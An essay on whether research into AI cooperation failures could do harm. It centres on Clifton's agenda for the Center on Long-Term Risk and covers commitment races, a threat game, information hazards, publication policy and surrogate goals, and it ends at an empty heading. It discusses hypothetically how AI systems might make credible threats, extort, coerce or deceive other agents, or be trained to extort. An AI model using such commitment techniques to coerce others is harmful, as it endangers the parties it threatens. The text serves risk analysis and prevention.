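# Whether research on AI cooperation failures could itself do harm

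## The concern in the 2019 agenda

Cooperation failures, such as wars, carried-out threats and collapsed negotiations, are interactions that leave the parties worse off than an available agreement would. Research on AI cooperation failures uses game theory, international relations and machine learning to study how such failures might arise between advanced AI systems, or between the people and states that use them, and how to prevent them. Some of these researchers have asked whether their work could backfire, because knowledge of threats and bargaining is useful to those who make threats as well as to those who want to avoid them.

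That question appears in Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Clifton wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It first came out as a series of posts in December 2019, when CLR was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, and the full text followed on CLR's website in January 2020. "Transformative" AI here means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clifton aims to prevent catastrophic cooperation failures among such systems. The agenda gives three ways in which they may differ from the humans whom earlier theorists of conflict had in mind. AI systems may be better or worse at making believable commitments, may be able to modify themselves or build successors, and may be able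 to model one another closely. The agenda is no longer CLR's current list of priorities. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), CLR published a new agenda in April 2026 on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off.

### Failures, commitments and threats

Clifton illustrates cooperation failure with a case from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries want the same indivisible territory. With made-up numbers, suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, the stronger one would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting itself. War then gives the stronger country 40 on average and the weaker one 20. If they drew lots at the same odds instead, they would average 60 and 40. Both do better with the lottery, so fighting is a failure by both countries' own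 standards.

The lottery only works if the loser hands over the territory afterwards, which is why so much of the agenda concerns credible commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey co-authored by Clifton, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. People already make credible commitments in many ways, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts among them. For example, a house buyer who puts a deposit in escrow stands to lose money by walking away.

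A threat is also a kind of commitment. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) defines it as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes. A deterrent threat, such as a sign on a gate warning of a dog, is meant to stop the opponent from doing something, and the threatener only has to wait. A compellent threat is meant to make the opponent do something, usually by a deadline, as when a hacker locks a hospital's files and demands payment by Friday. Both kinds share a weakness, which is that the threatener has to carry them out only after they have failed, and loses something by doing so. A target who knows this may doubt the threat and defy it.

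### The paragraph on downsides

Clifton discusses the possible harms of research on cooperation failures in section 2.5, a single paragraph. Clifton asks what the potential downsides of greater technical understanding are, and calls this a key strategic question for the rest of the agenda. One is that insights about credible commitment could "increase rather than decrease the efficacy and likelihood of compellent threats". The other is that naively applying idealized models of rationality may do more harm than good, as some have argued it did in Cold War strategy. Clifton concludes that the risks and limits of technical progress are an important research topic in their own right.

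Clifton identifies a backfire risk, the chance that work meant to reduce a harm increases it, and proposes more research in response. Clifton puts no probability on either harm and, in that paragraph, describes no mechanism for them. The paragraph does not use the term "information hazard", which means a risk of harm from spreading true information. Clifton also doesn't say whether researchers should publish what they find, so using the paragraph to support either secrecy or openness would require further argument.

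### Commitment races

Section 2.2 of the agenda, where Clifton discusses commitment more generally, helps explain the worry about threats. It starts with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. Without any means of commitment, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other does better to swerve and lose 1 than to crash and lose 10, so the first driver wins. But the other driver has the same reason to throw out the wheel first, and if both do it at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

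Clifton calls this dynamic a commitment race, an idea taken from Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). Kokotajlo argues that agents who judge actions purely by their expected consequences will want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. For example, two AI systems might each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently and end up at war when they meet years later. Kokotajlo described these claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though a note from September 2020 describes the problem as among the most important things to be thinking about.

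Clifton is unsure whether transparency would solve this. A country that monitors its rival closely will probably notice work on a doomsday device. But transparency also gives a driver in a game of chicken more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see it happen.

Clifton also grants that enforceable contracts, a form of commitment, seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade. But only some commitments are legally enforceable. A blackmailer, for example, typically cannot arrange to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat, even though this would make the threat far more believable. Clifton wonders how much worse or better things would go if people could commit to anything at all, and asks, "What are the main costs from increased commitment ability?" In section 2.5, Clifton asks the same question about research that might increase this ability.

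Later work gives partial answers. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. One of their examples is ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data once the victim pays. The hacker needs to make a believable promise, and so do the two countries with the disputed territory.

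The ability to make commitments can lower players' total payoff even when nobody is extorting anybody. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) gives an example in which a sender has information and a receiver chooses an action. Without commitments, their payoffs add up to 6 in every equilibrium. If both can simultaneously commit to destroying some of their own money if a particular outcome occurs, there is an equilibrium in which the total is 5. Neither player has to destroy any money in that equilibrium, but the commitments steer them away from the more efficient action. The example shows that such losses are possible, but not how often extra commitment ability would cause them in practice.

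The hopeful view also has support within the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In CLR's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton and two colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) may be much better than humans at making credible commitments. An AGI could let a counterpart inspect a copy of it, or build a successor system whose goal is to follow a treaty. Both methods would help rivals keep the peace. But it seems that an inspected copy could prove that a threat is sincere just as well.

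### A threat game

Clifton's agenda contains a small model of extortion that shows how an insight about commitment could do harm. A Threatener decides whether to threaten a Target, who either gives in or refuses. Clifton uses the game to introduce surrogate goals, goals an agent adopts so that others threaten those instead of what it values. In each cell the Target's payoff comes first.

| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
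|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Clifton concedes in a footnote that the table is too simple because it assumes that threats are credible, so a refused threat always leads to −10 and −2. Under the standard theory of rational play, which Clifton sets out earlier in the agenda, a refused threat would never be carried out. The Threatener would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying it out after the Target had refused. A rational Threatener would therefore back down, and a rational Target would expect this and refuse.

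Most real threats are neither certain to be carried out nor empty. Let *c* be the chance that the Threatener carries out a threat after the Target refuses, and assume that neither side loses anything if the threat is not carried out. This report adds *c* and the following analysis to Clifton's table; neither is in Clifton's agenda. A Target who refuses expects to lose 10*c*, while one who gives in loses 5 for certain, so the Target gives in when *c* is above one half.

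| Chance *c* | Target's payoff from refusing | Target's payoff from giving in | Target's choice | Threatener's payoff from threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −4 | −5 | Refuse | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | −6 | −5 | Give in | 5 |

The Threatener does better to leave the Target alone when *c* is 0.4, but at 0.6 the threat works and so is worth making. Only the threat's credibility to the Target has changed, yet both its efficacy and its likelihood, the two things Clifton worries about, have risen. If researchers found a way for an AI system to prove that it cannot back out of a commitment, an extortionist could use it to raise *c* from 0.4 to 0.6 without acquiring any new weapon.

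Economists and strategists have long thought about threats in roughly these terms. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, used a similar two-by-two game and treated the threatener's problem as making the threat plausible enough. He listed four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure of what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational (or being so). He thought successful blackmail was in the end an art, beyond the scope of logic. One way to put the concern in section 2.5 is that research on commitment might make blackmail less of an art.

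The concern has less force in some cases, because an insight does damage in this model only if it raises *c* past the threshold at which the Target gives in. Raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.4 changes nothing because the Target still refuses, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing because the Target was already giving in. The threshold is the loss from giving in divided by the loss threatened, so it falls as threats get bigger. If the Threatener could inflict a loss of 100 instead of 10, a *c* of just over 0.05 would be enough. This is an uncomfortable result for an organisation that worries about astronomical stakes, since very large threats would need very little credibility.

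Giving in also does a different kind of harm from a carried-out threat. When the Target pays, 5 moves from one party to the other and nothing is destroyed. When the Target refuses and the Threatener follows through, they lose 12 between them. Players who calculate correctly would avoid that outcome at *c* = 0.6, but Clifton points out that players may sometimes reach it anyway. With fully credible threats, the game has two stable outcomes: either the Threatener threatens and the Target gives in, or the Threatener makes no threat because the Target would refuse. If each side expects the outcome that favours it, the Threatener makes a threat, the Target refuses, and the threat is carried out.

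### When the target can commit

So far, only the Threatener has had the commitment device. The outcome looks much better if the Target has it instead. If the Threatener knows that the Target is committed to refusing, a threat can only leave the Threatener worse off, so it makes none and both get 0. Hammond and colleagues note this defensive use of commitment and compare it to a refusal to negotiate with terrorists. The Target doesn't have to refuse every time to deter threats. If the Threatener is certain to follow through and the Target gives in with probability *g*, the Threatener's average payoff is 5*g* − 2(1 − *g*), which is negative as long as *g* is below two sevenths.

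The payoffs depend on when each side commits. A Target whose refusal is known in advance gets 0, while a Threatener who visibly commits before the Target does gets 5. If both commit at once, without seeing the other do so, the payoffs are −10 and −2, the worst in the table for each player. This is the commitment race again, with extortion in place of cars. Slantchev likewise warns that in crises between states, a move that leaves the opponent the last chance to avoid disaster fails if the opponent is already committed. So a discovery that makes commitment easier for everyone could prevent threats or cause more of them to be carried out, depending on who uses it first and whether the other side can see it.

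### Idealized models

The agenda also illustrates Clifton's other worry, about naive use of idealized models, with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the standard theory, the second player accepts any offer. But people typically reject unfair splits, even though they lose money by doing so. Clifton observes that this is equivalent to carrying out the threat in a one-shot threat game, and adds that AI systems may behave similarly if humans stay involved in their decisions, or if training among other agents gives them humanlike habits.

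An adviser who trusted the standard theory would tell the Target that the threat is empty and that refusing carries no loss. But if the Threatener follows through 80 percent of the time, that advice is bad even though the theory is internally correct, because the Target loses 8 on average by refusing and would have lost only 5 by paying.

Even a proposal for avoiding conflict can have this problem. Clifton suggests that each agent in a game like Chicken could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split of the prize. If both agents work out the same split, neither carries out its threat. Clifton calls the scheme brittle because it fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions (formulas for dividing gains between parties) or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Game theorists have proposed several such formulas, and people in experiments often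 settle on divisions that match none of the standard ones. If two designers each took a different formula to be the rational one, their systems could make these conditional commitments, reject each other's splits, and carry out their threats.

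## The case for holding back, and what CLR has done

Clifton's worry supports holding back only if spreading knowledge about threats could itself do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of risk an "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), and included true information that does no harm itself but enables someone to cause it. As the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Information hazard* (2022) points out, whether to suppress an information hazard depends partly on moral views, such as whether new knowledge is good in itself, and partly on what suppression would probably achieve.

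### Ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. The most familiar type is the data hazard, in which specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Research on AI conflict contains few such details, so other types matter more.

An idea hazard is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. The equivalent in research on extortion would be a new way for an AI system to make its threats believable. A paper might describe the method in a paragraph without the engineering, and a skilled programmer could still supply the rest. The argument for holding back is weaker for old ideas. Ellsberg was lecturing in 1959 on how blackmailers could bind themselves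 to carry out their threats, so restating the point today gives an extortionist little.

Repeating information that is already available could still create an attention hazard by drawing notice to it. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm has countless methods to consider, most of them ineffective, and that experts narrow the search when they reveal which ones worry them. A ranking of the threats that AI systems handle worst could help an extortionist in this way, even if every threat on the list had already been published. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can also backfire, since an adversary who notices somebody hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

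A template hazard comes from an example that people can copy, such as a bad role model. In this field, the example might be software. Suppose researchers train a model to extort other models so that they can test defences against it. Releasing that model would give others a working tool for extortion, whereas a written summary of the experiment would give them only the idea.

Bostrom's list also includes a commitment hazard, the risk that learning something weakens one's ability to commit. This could hurt the targets of extortion. A firm that never opens messages from blackmailers is hard to threaten, but it would lose that protection if a study of bargaining persuaded it to start reading them. The research would then do harm even if no extortionist ever saw it.

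### Why publication is hard to correct

Researchers who hold back a result can still publish it later. They cannot undo publication, because other people will have saved copies and AI developers may have trained models on the text. A retraction tells readers that a claim is wrong, so it does not help when a claim is harmful because it is correct.

This gives researchers a reason to wait even when publication looks beneficial on average. Suppose a paper on commitment has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 12 units of harm. Publishing it now would do 1.2 units of good on average. If a year's delay would reveal whether the paper is beneficial or harmful, but reduce any benefit by 2 units, waiting would do 4.8 units of good on average, because the researchers would publish only if the paper were beneficial. But if they learn nothing in that year, they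 have only lost time. So the case for waiting depends on somebody using the delay to find out whether publication is safe.

Even if most researchers hold back, one may publish. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The problem can arise even when nobody in the group is malicious or careless. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic member determines what happens, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

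The curse gets worse as the group grows. Imagine that nine research teams make the same discovery, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each team has a 10 percent chance of wrongly favoring publication. If all nine decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 61 percent. If they vote and follow the majority, the chance of publication falls to about one in a thousand. These figures assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same literature will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less of a safeguard.

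Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by discussing the decision together before anyone acts. Deferring to the group may be getting harder in research on AI cooperation, partly because CLR has succeeded in building the field. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit funder, committed $15 million, partly on CLR's advice, to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which funds research on cooperation involving AI. The center also gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a laboratory on the subject. More researchers can now make discoveries about commitment, and each can decide to publish.

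### CLR's reviews and plans

CLR reported these grants in its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. It also said there that it had developed more considered views on "potential backfire risks from our work", but didn't say what they were. It described its best candidate interventions against s-risks as either indirect, such as doing more research, or "non-robust", which meant that it should study them further before implementing them. After extensive discussions about whether efforts to shape the long-term future could have large unintended consequences, some staff had started to explore methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. CLR's caution here was about acting on its research, and it still published twelve research reports that year.

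In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), CLR wrote that a significant majority of the year's research on the causes of conflict had not reached its target audiences. CLR explained that much of the research was unfinished work on evaluating interventions and language models, which it intended to summarise for outsiders and in some cases publish. It had also shared internal documents with individual researchers elsewhere. Two researchers outside the conflict group had "a large number of unpublished ideas" to write up, and CLR said it had been less successful at getting such work to its audience than it would like, which suggests that it was not trying to keep the ideas hidden.

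The same review contains a more direct sign of concern about information hazards. Tristan Cook, who had built models of alien civilizations and of when to spend money on AI safety, planned to model how information hazards spread. Such a model could have helped researchers judge how long a withheld idea would stay contained. It doesn't seem to have been published, as CLR's *Research* page, which catalogues 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026, lists no such model from 2022 onwards. Cook, who became CLR's Managing Director in 2025, may have dropped the project or kept it internal.

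The best candidate for deliberate secrecy is CLR's 2023 work on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements, since it is so close to the worry in section 2.5. Clifton, by then Executive Director, described most of this work as "non-public" in a review of the year. Clifton wrote that CLR had "accumulated a lot of research debt", and didn't attribute the lack of publication to hazards. CLR's priority for the first half of 2024 was to turn its internal progress into outputs it could share. One of these was an "overseer's manual", which would advise people in charge of advanced AI systems on how to stop the systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies.

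CLR's *2025 Plans* devoted a research programme to the question of backfire. CLR called it "strategic readiness" and defined it as understanding when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risk. Researchers would plan for different scenarios and model the effects of interventions to identify the conditions in which to act.

One public result is a short memo, *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), by Anthony DiGiovanni of CLR. An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it does change the target in that direction, without causing harm elsewhere that outweighs the benefit. Work on AI safety might lack implementation robustness, for example, if it made AI companies complacent and so increased the risk it was meant to reduce. Clifton's worry about commitment is mainly about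 implementation robustness, since the goal of lasting agreements may be sound even if publishing research on them does harm.

CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that much of the other strategic readiness research remained non-public. CLR gave no explicit reason, but noted that the research had mainly supported its other two agendas. For 2026 it planned to analyse how its interventions might backfire and to watch for real-world developments that would signal it was time to act. The review also mentions research on training conditions that may make AI models spiteful. Knowing what produces spite could help someone create it as well as prevent it, but CLR said only that this work was not yet published.

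In 2026 CLR discussed some of these dangers openly. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni warns that AI systems could lock in incompatible demands, as in a commitment race. He also considers how attempts to reduce conflict could backfire by leading a system to demand more, which makes conflict more likely, or to demand less, which makes the system easier to exploit. Safe Pareto improvements appeal to CLR partly because, other things being equal, they leave demands unchanged. But interventions meant to keep these improvements available could still have large negative side effects. This is one reason CLR plans to look for narrow, unambiguous reasoning failures in current models instead of studying their bargaining behaviour in general.

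The agenda also contains information an exploiter might want. DiGiovanni writes that an algorithm in an earlier paper by CLR researchers needs reworking because it offers the other side a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The algorithm is theoretical, so the disclosure probably carries little risk, but it shows that CLR doesn't withhold everything of this kind. In August 2026 CLR planned to run a four-week online course on safe Pareto improvements, open to applicants who had never engaged with its research. It has restricted some material, including a code repository for testing models, but offered to invite collaborators to the repository.

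CLR may have an internal policy on information hazards, but neither its reviews nor its *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, mentions one. The AI company Conjecture has published an *Internal Infohazard Policy*, under which staff consult a project leader or an appointed coordinator when in doubt. Without something similar from CLR, outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished result is dangerous, unfinished or just not yet written up. CLR's record is therefore good evidence that it worries about its research backfiring, but little evidence that this worry explains what it leaves unpublished.

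### The 2019 communication guidelines

CLR has followed written guidelines on public communication, but they concern a different danger, that pessimism about the future could inspire violence. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* for the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute, as CLR was then called. They feared that a reader who expected the future to contain more bad than good, and who believed in maximizing expected value whatever anyone else thinks, might act on these beliefs literally and try to cause human extinction. They added that such attempts would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering.

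The guidelines therefore encourage writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks instead of how bad the future could be. Writers who do discuss the broader question should include the best opposing arguments, put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and imagine how their least sophisticated reader might react. This advice addresses something closer to what Bostrom calls an ideological hazard, in which an idea does harm by combining with other ideas people hold. It doesn't cover knowledge that would help someone make threats. CLR planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 but later extended its commitment to them until at least the end of 2022.

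Simon Knutsson, a philosopher whose website hosts a copy of the guidelines, accused the foundation of using them to suppress debate. The foundation's defense is in the guidelines themselves, which say they do not ask anyone to lie or distort their views and tell writers to choose honesty when it conflicts with cooperation.

The text gives each side some support. It asks writers to reconsider publishing work whose core message is that destroying the world would be praiseworthy, and it recommends sharing risky material privately, so it clearly aims to keep some arguments from the public. It also lists access to large donors and leading researchers among the expected benefits of cooperation, which gives critics reason to suspect that money influenced what people felt able to say. But its advice was voluntary, apart from its refusal to tolerate the advocacy of violence, and it included guidance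 on how to write responsibly about pessimistic views.

### What restraint costs

Vollmer and colleagues claimed that circulating drafts privately keeps many of the benefits of publication without the risks. They asked readers of their own document to check with one of them before sharing it further, but anyone can now read it online. Conjecture's policy illustrates how quickly secrecy weakens as a group grows. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21 percent. A smaller group is safer, but it has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

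CLR has had trouble getting outside criticism even without a policy of secrecy. In its review of 2021, it said that it did not systematically evaluate its research, especially through external peers, and called this "not ideal". Its 2022 series of posts on AI conflict got little engagement, so publishing doesn't guarantee criticism either. But outside advice has changed CLR's plans. At a workshop it held in February 2026 on proposals for AI companies, attendees from elsewhere stressed the need to clarify concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR built both into the agenda it published in April. It would not have had this advice if it had kept the proposals to itself.

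Caution, like optimism, can go wrong because of one team's mistake. If any team can veto publication, the most optimistic team can't publish alone, but the most pessimistic team decides for everyone. Suppose that nine teams agree to publish only if none of them objects, and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a beneficial paper for a harmful one. They would block 61 percent of beneficial papers.

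Some of the lost papers would have helped people defend themselves. An extortionist needs only one working method, but every potential target has to learn how to resist it. Technical staff at AI companies are among those who need this knowledge, since they make training and deployment decisions but may know little about the game theory of commitment. DiGiovanni plans to write for this audience, and could hardly warn them against reckless commitments without explaining how commitments work.

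Some defences also fail if they are secret. As in the threat game, a commitment to refuse works only if the extortionist knows about it. The same is true of surrogate goals, because an extortionist can't target a goal they don't know about.

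## The case for going ahead selectively

Researchers who want people to have these defences can publish their work and try to limit the harm through their choice of topics. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) make a detailed case for this approach in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Most of them worked at the AI company DeepMind. They wanted AI researchers to study cooperation as a problem in its own right. They devoted one section to how such research could do harm, and explained why they expected it to do more good.

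### Three possible harms

Cooperation can hurt people outside the group that cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals who trade on the dark web using cryptocurrencies and reputation systems, and bidders who collude in auctions. Suppose two bidders value a painting at $100 and $90, and the seller will accept $10. If the bidders compete, the price rises to about $90. If they collude, one of them buys the painting for $10 and they share the $80 saved, all of which the seller loses.

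AI systems could learn to coerce others as a by-product of learning to cooperate, which is the harm closest to Clifton's worry. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from another through threats or force. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses as well as deals they will accept. An agent that has learned to send messages others believe can use the same skill to deceive them. The ability to make commitments helps an agent make threats as well as promises.

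Some cooperation also depends on coercion. When two firms sign a contract, each agrees to be punished if it breaks the terms, which is why the other can trust it. An AI system that could never punish anyone might therefore struggle to keep an agreement going. Competition between groups has also been one of the main ways people learned to cooperate within them. If developers train AI systems by making teams compete, the systems may learn to cooperate and coerce at the same time.

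### Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

Dafoe and colleagues propose the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" as a baseline. It holds that large and widely shared increases in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off on balance. The hypothesis doesn't cover a method that only one company or government can use, because the increase would not be widely shared.

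Dafoe and colleagues' simplest argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. They think that if nearly everyone gets better at cooperating, the direct gains will often be larger than the side effects. This is plausible for trade, where most deals hurt nobody, but less convincing for the colluding bidders, whose gain exactly equals the seller's loss. They accept that the strength of the argument depends on the social context and on which abilities improve.

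They also argue that history suggests large cooperative structures do better than small parasitic or rivalrous ones, since single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and then to large states. But states often grew by conquering their neighbours, so their success came partly from coercion. A structure that outcompetes others is also not necessarily better for those who live in it or next to it.

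The argument most relevant to threats is that when both sides get better at coercion, their gains tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train hard, neither gains much of an advantage over the other. But gains in cooperative skill add up, and people have reason to help others cooperate better.

The chess comparison doesn't hold in Clifton's threat game. One chess player's gain is the other's loss, so training can't leave both worse off. But if the Threatener and the Target each acquire a commitment device and use it at the same time, the threat is carried out, which is the worst outcome for both. Neither has coerced the other, so in that sense their new abilities cancel out, but both would have been better off without them.

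Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works best for coercion that moves wealth from one agent to another without destroying anything, as when the Target pays in the threat game. They add that destructive capabilities often cancel out too, through deterrence. Leaders with nuclear weapons are much more careful with each other, they argue, which is why the world has not seen more destruction since those weapons were invented.

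Deterrence makes war less likely but also more damaging, and a good record so far is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the risk of nuclear war were half a percent a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be 67 percent. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", which was meant to make its deterrent credible by guaranteeing a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, the system left little chance of stopping the launch. A deterrent that usually works should therefore give little reassurance to an organisation like CLR.

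The hypothesis is therefore more persuasive for cooperation research as a whole than for commitment research, where improvement by both sides can destroy value. Dafoe and colleagues themselves ask whether researchers can find capabilities that are much more useful for cooperation than for coercion.

### Differential progress

Looking for such capabilities is a form of differential progress, which means advancing protective or cooperative work faster than work that raises risk. CAIF gives an example in *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course. Fewer people die if seat belts arrive before fast cars than after them, even though the world ends up with both. On this view, a result that could help extortionists is still acceptable if it helps their targets more or reaches the targets sooner.

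Dafoe and colleagues suggest several tools that may favour cooperation. One is cheap talk, meaning messages that agents can send without loss or commitment. An agent that finds it is being misled can stop listening, so both sides will probably keep using the channel only if it benefits them both. They also mention trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed.

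On commitment, they ask whether multilateral mechanisms such as legal contracts favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. There is good reason to think so, because a Threatener with a unilateral device can commit to punishing the Target without anyone's consent. If the device required the Target's signature, the Target would refuse, because it is better off without a threat.

But the Threatener could get around this by signing a contract with an accomplice. Suppose it promises to pay the accomplice 3 if it ever backs down from a threat. It would lose only 2 by carrying out the threat, so it would now rather follow through, and the Target has reason to believe the threat. The contract is multilateral, but it has the same effect as a unilateral commitment. Multilateral contracts favour cooperation only if whoever enforces them refuses to enforce contracts of this kind, or if everyone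 they affect has to sign.

Hammond and colleagues chose their recommendations on commitment with differential progress in mind. They propose keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and designing AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. Both measures could stop a mistaken threat from being carried out. But the measures could also make useful promises less believable because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene.

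Hammond and colleagues also recommend building trust in ways that rely less on commitment devices. For example, if every AI agent had a unique identifier, agents could build up reputations, as sellers do in online marketplaces. An extortionist could also use this system to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would suffer a loss each time it carried one out and would have to avoid punishment afterwards. An honest trader has neither problem, so reputation seems to favour cooperation, though less so where nobody punishes extortionists. Hammond and colleagues concede that it will generally be impossible to separate the good uses of commitment entirely from the bad ones.

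### How CAIF applies the idea

CAIF has made differential progress part of its funding policy. It wants to support capabilities that improve social welfare in many settings, and to advance them relative to capabilities that are also useful for deception, manipulation or disempowering others. Dafoe and Clifton, who have written about the dangers of this research, are trustees of CAIF, which is one of the field's main funders.

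The policy is hard to apply because the same capability can have both desirable and undesirable uses. In its guidance for grant applicants, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, CAIF says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and measurements that distinguish the two. CAIF also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. This matters for threats, because two systems may be equally able to commit to them while only one is inclined to. CAIF's policy assumes that differential progress is possible, and CAIF invites research on how far this is true.

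CAIF is similarly frank in its course for students, which assigns section 2.5 of Clifton's agenda and then asks what differential progress would look like in research on cooperative AI. CAIF calls this an important and difficult question that "does not yet have a clear answer". One reason is that protections are hard to invent before the dangers appear, just as the need for seat belts might have been hard to see before the first car accidents. CAIF also warns that nearly every capability that gives an AI system influence over others is dual-use. For example, agents need to be able to punish one another to uphold social norms, but the same ability would make a misaligned system more dangerous.

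According to CAIF, people in the field often weigh the risks when they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish. It advises them to err on the side of caution and to consult colleagues who care about safety, because publication is often irreversible. Those who favour holding back give similar advice. The main difference is that CAIF expects researchers to go ahead with most projects and to stop for the risky ones.

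CAIF's calls for proposals put less emphasis on these risks. *Research Grants 2025* asked applicants to start by submitting details about themselves, a proposal of up to two pages, and an estimate of the project's cost and length, but did not list a discussion of possible harms among these requirements. In June 2026 CAIF announced a larger fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, invites work on the safety of large groups of AI agents, including tests of the protocols they use to make commitments. It does not ask applicants to address downsides, but the application details are in a separate document, which might.

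Andrew Critch and David Krueger took a more systematic approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), which discusses 29 directions for AI research and considers the possible harmful side effects of each. A funder could copy this by asking each applicant for a paragraph on how the project might backfire. Some applicants would treat the question as a formality, but it would at least prompt those who believe their work is harmless to consider the risks. CAIF's course already includes a similar exercise, in which students spend 45 minutes looking for downsides in the papers they have read and name any paper that seems to have none.

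### Surrogate goals as a test case

Surrogate goals are among the best examples of research that tries to help the targets of threats without helping those who make them. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first blog post about it in 2017. For instance, an agent might come to care about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size. If an extortionist then threatened to make the sphere, carrying out the threat would do no real damage.

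Clifton adds this option to the threat game. The Target appoints a representative, which treats the surrogate goal as if it mattered and gives in to threats as often as the Target would have. A threat against the surrogate goal costs the Threatener 1.9 to carry out instead of 2, so the Threatener has a slight reason to prefer it. Suppose the representative refuses one threat in five:

| What the Threatener threatens | Target's average payoff | Threatener's average payoff |
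|---|---|---|
| The Target's real goal | −6 | 3.60 |
| The surrogate goal | −4 | 3.62 |

The Target gains 2 on average and the Threatener gains only 0.02. Nearly all of the benefit goes to the potential victim, as it would if differential progress worked perfectly.

However, surrogate goals do not stop extortion, because the Target still hands over 5 whenever its representative gives in. Baumann acknowledges this in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and adds that a malicious agent could become more powerful with the resources it extorts. The Target also has to choose a surrogate goal that takes the right amount of resources to threaten. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that a threatener may have private information about how many resources each kind of threat would take. The Threatener will ignore a surrogate goal that takes too many resources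 to threaten, while one that takes too few may attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

Clifton also warns that an agent with one surrogate goal might adopt a second to protect the first, and then a third. Each has to be a little more attractive to threaten than the one before, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with a single surrogate goal.

### Kovařík's objection

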